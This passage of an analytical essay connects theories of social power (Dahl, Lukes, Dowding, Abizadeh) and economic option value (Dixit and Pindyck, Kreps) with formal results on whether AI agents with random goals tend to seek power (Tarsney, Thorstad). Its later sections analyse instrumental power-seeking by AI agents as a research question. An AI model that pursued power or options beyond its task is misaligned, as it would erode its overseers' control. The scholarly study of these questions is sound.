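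The loss also affects what the agent can choose not to do. Vetter observes in *Are Abilities Dispositions?* that people can refrain only from actions they were able to perform. An agent in the hall can refrain from entering B. Once it is in room A, it still stays out of B, but because it can no longer enter B, it isn't refraining from doing so.

Lukes eventually accepted that power is a capacity. In the 1974 first edition of his book, he had defined the exercise of power as affecting someone against their interests. In the second edition, he called it a mistake to define power this way, because people may have power they never need to exercise. He added that someone can also be powerful by serving other people's interests.

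*Misinterpreting Dahl on power* (2015) argues that Dahl's critics have not always described his views accurately. Dahl distinguished the abstract concept of power from the working definitions researchers adopt for particular studies. On this reading, he used the successes in New Haven only to detect power, and did not commit the exercise fallacy. His 1957 formula supports this reading, since it applies equally to a teacher who never threatens anyone.

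Parietti (2015), in *On the Concept of Power*, makes the more basic objection that Dahl's definition is circular, because to say that someone "can" do something already means that they have the power to do it. The formulas for AI agents avoid this problem because the model specifies in advance which actions are available and where they lead. But whoever builds the model must decide what the agent can do before any formula can measure its power.

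### Evidence for a power nobody has used

Dahl had a good reason for insisting on visible contests. In *A Critique of the Ruling Elite Model* (1958), he pointed out that a theory of hidden rulers can be almost impossible to disprove. If a city's official leaders are shown not to be a ruling elite, a believer can say that a secret group stands behind them. If that group doesn't rule either, the believer can suggest another behind it.

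Contests help because they show whose wishes prevail when people disagree. If three people in the hall all want A and the group goes to A, an observer learns nothing about who could have taken the group to B. Nelson Polsby, who shared Dahl's approach, thought that direct conflict came closest to an experimental test of people's capacities.

Dahl was also cautious about generalizing from one contest to another. Menge (2018), in *The role of power in social explanation*, explains that Dahl in effect treated each power as a disposition that manifests in only one way, so influence over schools is no evidence of influence over party nominations. For Lukes, power can manifest in many ways, and success on one issue gives some reason to expect success on others. Lukes's view makes power more useful for explaining events but claims about it harder to check.

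One reply to Dahl is that his own definition depends on events that nobody observes. A researcher who sees the student read the book after the threat doesn't see what the student would have done without it. The researcher has to estimate this from similar students or from the student's past behavior, and could in the same way estimate the effect of a threat that nobody has made.

One can also examine what a power depends on. We know that an unbroken glass is fragile because we know what it is made of and have seen similar glasses break. In one of Menge's examples, a boss can make people work overtime because they are afraid of being fired. This works only if the personnel department stops paying anyone the boss fires and security keeps them out of the building. Rather than check only the boss's legal authority, an investigator can ask whether the personnel and security staff would cooperate,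 and why. If they would do so only because they are fond of the boss, the power may disappear when their feelings change.

A third kind of evidence comes from people who adjust their behavior because they anticipate someone else's reaction. Researchers can compare places where people have reason to expect opposition with places where they do not, even though Dahl's supporters objected that inaction leaves no event to study. Matthew Crenson made such a comparison in *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), which Lukes praises. East Chicago and Gary, neighboring steel cities in Indiana, had similar air pollution, but East Chicago regulated it in 1949 and Gary waited until 1962. Crenson attributed the delay largely to the reputation of U.S. Steel, Gary's dominant employer, which kept the issue off the agenda for years without the company having to campaign against it. The cities differed in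 other ways too, so the comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment, but it shows how unused power can have observable consequences.

Dahl's side also relied on anticipation when it suited their argument. *A Critique of the Elitist Theory of Democracy* quotes the claim that most citizens have moderate indirect influence because elected officials keep voters' "real or imagined preferences" constantly in mind. By the same reasoning, a steel company can have influence without doing anything.

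These replies show that claims about unused power can be tested, though often not conclusively. Dahl's objection still applies to anyone who attributes power to a hidden group without saying what would have happened differently if the group had wanted something else.

### A power that can be used only once

Suppose a governor may pardon one of three prisoners before one o'clock, and pardons prisoner A at noon. This case is much like the hall. Before noon there are four possible outcomes, including no pardon, and afterward the governor can no longer affect which one occurs. The table compares this governor with three others.

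| Governor | Can pardon someone in the morning | Can pardon someone after one o'clock | Has freed a prisoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the only pardon | Yes | No | Yes |
| Lets the only pardon expire | Yes | No | No |
| Has unlimited pardons and uses one | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Never had a pardon | No | No | No |

Exercising a power does not in itself reduce it, since the governor with unlimited pardons has as much power after granting one as before. The governor with a single pardon loses power by using it because the law allows only one. Even then, a governor who uses it at noon loses only one hour of power, because the pardon would have expired at one o'clock anyway. How much power an agent loses by using an option therefore depends on what would have happened to the option otherwise, just as a side-effect penalty depends on the baseline used.

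Adding dates removes any contradiction between the two views. The governor had the power to pardon until noon, exercised it at noon, and has not had it since. The claims that the governor was powerful at noon and is powerless now can both be true. Dowding, in *Power: ambiguous not vague*, similarly recommends using subscripts to distinguish a word's two meanings. Haugaard, in *The four dimensions of power*, goes further and argues that looking for the best general definition of power makes as little sense as looking for the best carpenter's tool.

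Even once we have dated each fact, which one matters depends on why we want to know. In *Nobody to shoot*, by Hayward and Lukes (2008), Lukes takes up Morriss's question of why we need concepts of power. In *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, Abizadeh (2025) reports Morriss's answer that we use them to work out how to get things done, assign responsibility, and judge social arrangements. A lawyer for prisoner B needs to know whether the governor can still grant a pardon. A reporter who asks why prisoner A is free needs to know who granted A's pardon. Someone who thinks no official should have the right to pardon will object to it even if every governor lets it expire.

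Dates also do not help the governor decide whether to sign. A governor who wanted to keep as much power as possible would wait until the last moment, while one who wanted to achieve as much as possible would sign. The governor still has to decide how much keeping the choice open for another hour is worth.

Someone can also lose an option and achieve the goal at different times. Dahl required some delay, however short, between an exercise of power and the response. If the prison releases A at three o'clock, the governor loses the other options at noon but achieves the goal three hours later.

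A one-time veto works differently because its holder can often get results by threatening to use it. Suppose a president can veto only one bill. Legislators drop a bill with probability 0.8 if the president threatens to veto it and 0.1 otherwise, so the president's power over them is 0.7 by Dahl's formula. If they drop the bill, the president has exercised power and still has the veto. If they pass it and the president vetoes it, the president has stopped the bill but can no longer make a credible threat. The president can therefore influence legislators many times, and uses up the veto only when a threat fails. A count like the one in New Haven would record the veto as a success but could miss the bills that legislators dropped or never introduced.

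Abizadeh describes a farmer who needs rain and intends to use a rainmaking machine if necessary, but it rains anyway. In Abizadeh's view, the farmer has exercised power because the plan guaranteed rain, even though the farmer never used the machine. If the machine had fuel for only one use, the farmer would have achieved the goal and still have the fuel.

Money is easier to use in part. Someone with $100 who spends $30 can still choose how to use the other $70, and the seller can now choose how to use the $30. In the hall, nobody gains the options the agent gives up. Whether the buyer has less power afterward depends on what the money bought, since a ladder makes new things possible and a meal mostly does not. Hobbes thought riches were power only when their owner was generous with them, because generosity wins friends and servants.

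Money is also a good test of the vehicle fallacy, because its owner can do very little with it if nobody will sell. Dowding argues that we can measure power by resources without committing a fallacy if we measure them relative to what other people have. In an auction, for example, $100 is enough to win if everyone else has $50, but not if someone else has $200 and wants the same thing.

### Getting one's way without acting

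Some people get what they want without using any power, and Dowding calls this *systematic luck* when it results from their position in society. He builds on Barry's distinction between power and luck, but systematic luck is not a matter of chance, as a lottery win is. His main example is capitalists in a democracy. Politicians face elections every few years and cannot risk the disruption of moving to socialism, so capitalists keep a system that suits them without having to intervene. Dowding accepts that capitalists may also be powerful. To find out, one would have to see whether they could respond if someone challenged their interests.

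Lukes and Haglund reply that capitalists constrain politicians simply by doing business, because a government's chances of re-election depend on the economy. They agree that a single favorable result may be luck, but think that a lasting match between one group's interests and political outcomes needs another explanation. Welfare provision and the distribution of income differ greatly between Scandinavia and other capitalist countries, which suggests that political choices affect how much power capitalists have. They argue that calling the result luck makes it look like fate and discourages people from asking who could change it.

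The same dispute arises over groups that fail to organize. Dowding emphasizes that a group can fail because of its own characteristics, even if nobody is trying to stop it. Lukes and Haglund answer that the powerful often affect how hard it is to organize. In the United States, for example, weak legal protection against being fired makes it riskier for workers to form a union.

Their examples show that people's good or bad fortune can have political causes. They don't show that everyone who benefits has power, because someone may benefit from an arrangement they could never influence. Abizadeh proposes testing for power by asking whether the outcome would change if the beneficiary wanted something else. A person who wants clean water and gets it from a system built long ago benefits without having power, because the pipes would still deliver water if they wanted kombucha instead.

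A mafia boss whose henchmen guess and carry out his wishes passes Abizadeh's test, although he gives no orders. Abizadeh calls this *elicitory power*, which works without any intentional action by the person who has it. Under Harms's measure, the queen whose servants read her body language had no power over her diet, because her orders made no difference. Abizadeh's test would give her that power, because her food depends on what she wants. The test would also give a great deal of power to a king whose servants carried him to whichever room he wanted, but none to an agent on a conveyor belt that always goes to A.

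The test is harder to apply when many people want the same thing. Abizadeh imagines a small business owner who cannot leave the area because of family responsibilities. The government keeps taxes low because it fears that hundreds of other owners will leave. If all the owners came to need better-educated workers, they would prefer higher taxes to fund schools, and the government would raise taxes. Abizadeh concludes that the owner who cannot leave has power too, because the outcome follows this owner's preferences as well as the other owners'.

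But this example changes all the owners' preferences together. If only the owner who cannot leave wanted higher taxes, taxes would not change. The test from *Power and Freedom in Mechanisms*, which varies one person's preferences and holds everyone else's fixed, would therefore attribute no power to this owner. That is close to Barry's view that people whose interests match those of powerful friends are lucky. Abizadeh's conclusion is more convincing for the owners as a group, since taxes depend on their combined preferences.

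An agent can also achieve a goal without using up its power when others anticipate what it would do. If a government keeps taxes low because it fears a large company will leave, the company gets the taxes it wants and can still leave later. The company loses that threat only if the government raises taxes anyway and the company leaves.

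## An irreversible investment: giving up options for value

The governor with one pardon has to decide whether signing it now is worth losing the option to use it later. Economists analyze such decisions by estimating the value of being able to act later and comparing it with the gain from acting now.

The method has two origins. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and a paper by Claude Henry from the same year are about projects that cause irreversible losses, such as building on wild land. Both show that if people will later learn more about the land's value, it can be right to wait even when the expected benefits of building exceed the costs. Economists working on finance developed a related idea, which Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck popularized in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. They compared an investment opportunity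 to a call option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a fixed price.

### A factory worth waiting for

In Dixit and Pindyck's example, a firm can build a factory for 1,600. The factory would make one widget a year forever at no running cost, but the firm could not undo the investment and recover its money. A widget sells for 200 now. Next year the price will change to 300 or 100, with equal probability, and then stay there. The interest rate is 10 percent, so an income of 1 a year forever, starting next year, is worth 10 today.

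Siddiqui (2011), in *TIØ 1*, a set of lectures based on the book, works out both choices:

- Build now: −1,600 + 200 + 200 × 10 = 600
- Wait a year and build only if the price rises: ½ × (−1,600/1.1 + 300 × 10) = 773

The first line uses 200 for the later years because that is the expected price. Waiting is worth more because the firm can stay out if the price falls to 100, when the factory would be worth only 1,100. Building now gives an expected profit of 600, while the opportunity to wait is worth 773, so the firm loses 173 by building now instead of waiting.

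Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, uses the same factory at half the size. He writes that a firm "kills" its option when it invests, and that the option's value should be counted in the cost of the investment. For the full-size factory, that cost is 1,600 + 773 = 2,373, more than the 2,200 the factory is worth. If the firm had to build now or never, it would have no option to give up and should build.

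### When building now is right

If the factory instead costs 1,250 and everything else stays the same, building now is worth 950 and waiting is worth 932, so the firm should build at once. Waiting becomes the better choice when the factory costs more than about 1,283.

The firm still loses its option. If the price falls, it ends up 50 worse off than if it had never built, a loss it could have avoided by waiting. But waiting would have meant giving up the first year's sales. The table splits the value of waiting into two parts and adds a third case, in which the factory costs only 1,000. The figures are rounded.

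| | Cost 1,600 | Cost 1,250 | Cost 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 600 | 950 | 1,200 |
| Build next year, whatever the price | 545 | 864 | 1,091 |
| Extra value from seeing the price first | 227 | 68 | 0 |
| Wait, then decide | 773 | 932 | 1,091 |

If the factory costs 1,250, waiting loses 86 through delay and gains 68 from information, so the firm does better to build now. If it costs 1,000, the firm would build even if the price fell, so by building now it gives up an option it would never use. Empowerment doesn't distinguish between these cases. Before building, the firm can have a factory or not, and afterward it can only have one, so its influence over whether it has a factory falls from 1 bit to 0 in every column.

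Economists measure the value of an option here in two ways. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, explains that Arrow, Fisher and Henry's *quasi-option value* is the value of learning if the firm waits, which is the third row of the table. Dixit and Pindyck's *option value* is how much the firm gains from being able to wait, compared with having to choose now or never, and it is 173, 0 and 0 in the three cases. An option value of 0 means only that waiting isn't worthwhile. In the middle case, the firm still gives up information that would have been useful.

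The size of the possible good news doesn't affect the decision, because the option to stay out is valuable only because of the futures in which the firm would use it. If the higher price were 400 instead of 300, building now and waiting would both be worth 500 more, since the firm would own the factory at that price whether it built now or waited. Siddiqui calls this the *bad news principle* and traces it to a 1983 paper by Ben Bernanke.

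### Waiting to learn one's goal

The same reasoning applies to the hall. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* notes that delay gains nothing if the decision-maker cannot resolve their ignorance, so an agent that is already certain it wants room A gains nothing by waiting.

Suppose instead that the agent doesn't yet know which room it will want, but will find out at the next step. It assigns probability p to wanting A, and the remaining probability to wanting B or C. Entering A now has an expected value of 9p, while waiting a step and then entering the right room has a value of 8.1. The agent should therefore enter A now only if p is above 0.9.

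This is also the point at which entering A starts to raise average optimal value. The two thresholds match because average optimal value measures a state's value to an agent that learns its goal on arriving there. It is a sensible guide for an agent that still expects to learn what it wants, but for one that already knows, it includes the value of information the agent doesn't need.

Waiting is also possible only while the option lasts. Pindyck gives the examples of a patent or mineral lease that is about to expire, and a competitor that is about to enter a market with room for only one firm. The less time a firm has to delay, the less irreversibility should affect its decision.

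### A menu and the item chosen from it

The factory example has only two possible future prices, and the investor knows what a profit is worth. David Kreps studied a more general case, in which a person chooses a menu now and picks one item from it later, and may not yet know what they will want.

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considers people for whom a menu is at least as good as any part of it. Such a person may strictly prefer the menu {A, B} to either {A} alone or {B} alone. Someone who knew their future taste would have no reason for this preference, since a menu containing only their favorite would be just as good.

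The theorem applies to a finite list of items and needs two conditions:

- Removing items from a menu never makes it better.
- If adding some items to a menu makes no difference, adding them to a larger menu that contains it makes no difference either.

If a person's ranking of menus meets both conditions, there is a set of possible future tastes, s, and a number u(x, s) for each item and taste, such that the person ranks menus by

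value of a menu = sum over tastes s of [the highest u(x, s) among items x on the menu]

Any ranking of this form also meets both conditions. The theorem shows that someone who values flexibility in this way ranks menus as if they had a list of possible tastes in mind, though Kreps does not assume that they have one.

Average optimal value has the same form if the agent makes one choice and receives one reward. The possible goals replace the tastes, and u is the reward for an item multiplied by the probability of the goal. Suppose the agent is equally likely to want A, B or C, and getting the item it wants gives a reward of 1. Then the menu {A, B, C} has a value of 1, {A, B} has a value of 2/3 and {A} has a value of 1/3.

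Choosing A reduces the menu to {A}. For each goal, the best item on the shorter menu can't be better than the best item on the longer one, so choosing can never increase a sum of this kind, however good the choice. The sum stays the same only if no goal with any weight ranks another item above A. Average optimal value can rise in the hall only because entering A also brings the reward a step closer, whereas in Kreps's comparison the person would choose at the same time from either menu.

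The sum also includes tastes that the person turns out not to have. If they already know they want A, only one term remains, and {A} is as good as the full menu. So whether they lose anything by choosing A depends on whether we value the menu before or after they learn their taste.

### When a shorter menu is better

Some people would rather have fewer options. Someone who plans to go into A may expect to be tempted by B at the last moment, and so may want B locked. This preference violates Kreps's first condition. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, extend the theory to allow for a preference for commitment. They also enlarge the set of choices under study so that a person's ranking determines the possible future tastes almost uniquely, which Kreps's version could not do. A person who fears temptation can benefit from having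 no way out of a room, apart from the value of the room itself.

A long menu can also be too hard to use. Heitzig and Potham consider a robot that decides how many options to offer a person who sometimes picks the wrong one. Each of k options achieves a different goal, and the person picks the right one with probability e^β/(e^β + k − 1), where a higher β means fewer mistakes. The number of options that gives the person the most individual power is about

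k = (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1)

Here ζ is the exponent that gives reliable abilities more weight. With β = 2 and ζ = 2, the best number of options is six, which gives the person 1.09 bits. Twenty options give only 0.65 bits, because the person gets the one they want just 28 percent of the time. Fifty options give −0.22 bits. A single option that the person can't miss gives 0 bits, so by this measure a person with fifty options gains power by losing all but one.

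### Power on a decision tree

Kreps's menus contain items that a person can have for certain. Christian Tarsney, in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, starts from a similar idea but lets chance affect what the agent gets. The agent moves through a *decision tree* with a finite number of steps. It chooses the branch at some points, and chance determines it at others. Every path ends in a final outcome, and the agent cares only about these outcomes.

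A *strategy* specifies what the agent would do at each of its choices, and may include tossing a coin. Each strategy produces a *lottery*, which assigns a probability to every final outcome. An agent's power at a point in the tree depends on the set of lotteries it can still obtain. In the simplest of Tarsney's definitions, one position gives at least as much power as another if its set of lotteries includes all of the other's.

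Suppose the agent has three steps to enter a room and ends up in the hall if it doesn't. Before it enters a room, it can bring about any of the four outcomes with certainty, which Tarsney calls *absolute power*. After it enters A, the only lottery left in its set is A with certainty.

In a tree without chance events, the set of lotteries the agent can obtain never grows. The agent can already obtain any lottery that would be available after its next move, by planning to make that move and then doing the same things. Every later set is therefore part of every earlier one. The agent's power stays level if it can still get everything offered by the branches it passes up, as when it walks down a corridor with no turnings or enters A through a two-way door with enough steps left to go anywhere else.

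On Tarsney's definition, someone who is certain to earn money if they work already has the power to do what the money will allow. This may seem odd, because people seem to gain power by working, saving and studying. POWER does rise as the agent walks down the corridor, because more distant rewards are discounted more.

Chance events allow the set to grow, and through them the agent can gain or lose power without doing anything. Suppose a coin toss will either unlock all three rooms or lock them for good. Before the toss, the agent has at most a 50 percent chance of getting into A. If the rooms unlock, it can enter A for certain, and its set includes everything it could obtain before and more. If they lock, it can only stay in the hall.

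Information also comes through chance events, since the agent doesn't know what it will learn. Tarsney points out that free information never shrinks the set, because the agent can always ignore it. The firm that waits for next year's price learns something useful but loses a year's sales, so its information isn't free.

### Whether agents with random goals choose power

Tarsney then asks how often an agent would choose the more powerful of two positions if its goals were drawn at random. The draw must not favor any outcome or rule out any pattern of preferences, and the agent must care about something. The agent maximizes expected utility, is certain that its goals won't change, and picks at random when two options are equally good.

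Under the simplest definition, the agent is more likely than not to choose the position with more power. Suppose one path leads to rooms A and B, the other leads to A, B and C, and each room is the favorite of a third of agents. Those who prefer C take the second path. The others can get their favorite either way, so they toss a coin. In total, 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 2/3 of agents take the second path. In Turner's fork, described earlier, the path with more power was optimal for only a third of agents because it took an extra step, but here the second path takes no extra step.

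A stronger result holds when one set lies inside another without touching its edge. The larger set then gives the agent better prospects whatever its goal, and the agent is almost certain to choose it. Suppose a faulty door marked A leads to A 70 percent of the time and otherwise leaves the agent in B, C or the hall with equal probability. The agent would choose absolute power over this door, because for any goal, some outcome is better than the door's mixture. It would even accept a small enough risk of something worse to get that power.

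Tarsney also compares positions that lead to different outcomes, by swapping outcomes before checking whether one set contains the other. This allows more positions to be ranked but weakens the prediction. In one example, the first path gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), and the second offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). The second path has more power because it offers a copy of the first path's lottery, with outcomes 1 and 2 swapped, and another lottery too. But an agent takes the first path if it prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 and the second if it prefers 2 to 1, so random agents are equally likely to take either. If the copy lies inside the larger set without touching its edge, random agents are again more likely to take the path with more power.

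### The moment of trading power for a goal

These results are less informative about an agent that is about to get what it wants. Suppose an agent in the hall can either enter A now or wait and choose among all four outcomes later. If all four are equally likely to be its favorite, three in four agents wait because they want something other than A. Those that want A are indifferent, since they can also get it by waiting, and half of them go in. So seven-eighths of random agents keep their power at this point.

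By the end, every agent has given up its power. At the last step, the agent chooses among four final outcomes, each of which leaves it a set containing one lottery. None of these outcomes gives more power than another, so we can't use the definition to predict which one the agent will choose. The tendency to choose power is therefore consistent with every agent eventually giving up all its power to achieve its goal.

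The stronger result doesn't apply to this trade if the goal is certain. The certainty of A is a corner of the set of all possible lotteries, so it can't lie entirely inside any other set. An agent that can have its favorite outcome for sure gains nothing from more power and has no reason to take a risk for it. If waiting had even a slight disadvantage, the agent would go in at once. With the faulty door, it would still be willing to give something up for more control. Its willingness to do so therefore depends less on how close it is to its goal than on how sure it is of getting it.

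Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict which positions random agents will prefer. For example, with the four outcomes in the hall, an agent in one position can rule out one outcome and get each of the others with probability 1/3. In a second position, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2 and get each of the others with probability 1/6. An agent that is happy with anything except B is certain to get an acceptable outcome in the first position, but has a 5/6 chance in the second. An agent that wants only A has a 1/3 chance of getting it in the first position and a 1/2 chance in the second. Which position has more power therefore depends on whether agents are usually easy or hard to please. POWER ranks all positions only after someone chooses the distribution of goals.

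Tarsney concludes that the results are most useful for predicting the behavior of agents that have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which would attract almost any agent that isn't already doing well. The results may be of little use for predicting what agents do in a world like today's, where seeking power is risky and rules out other things worth having, such as a quiet private life.

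Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, is more skeptical. He distinguishes the claim that power would help an agent achieve many goals from the claim that the agent will pursue power. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare. An agent with several goals may pass up power because of what getting it would require, just as the firm passes up a valuable option when keeping it costs too much.

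Tarsney partly answers this objection by arguing that if we know nothing about an agent's goals, it is as likely to be attracted to power for its own sake as to be averse to it, so these attitudes needn't change which choice is more likely. But people choose how to train AI agents, so the agents' goals may be far from random, and Tarsney does not argue that they will be random.
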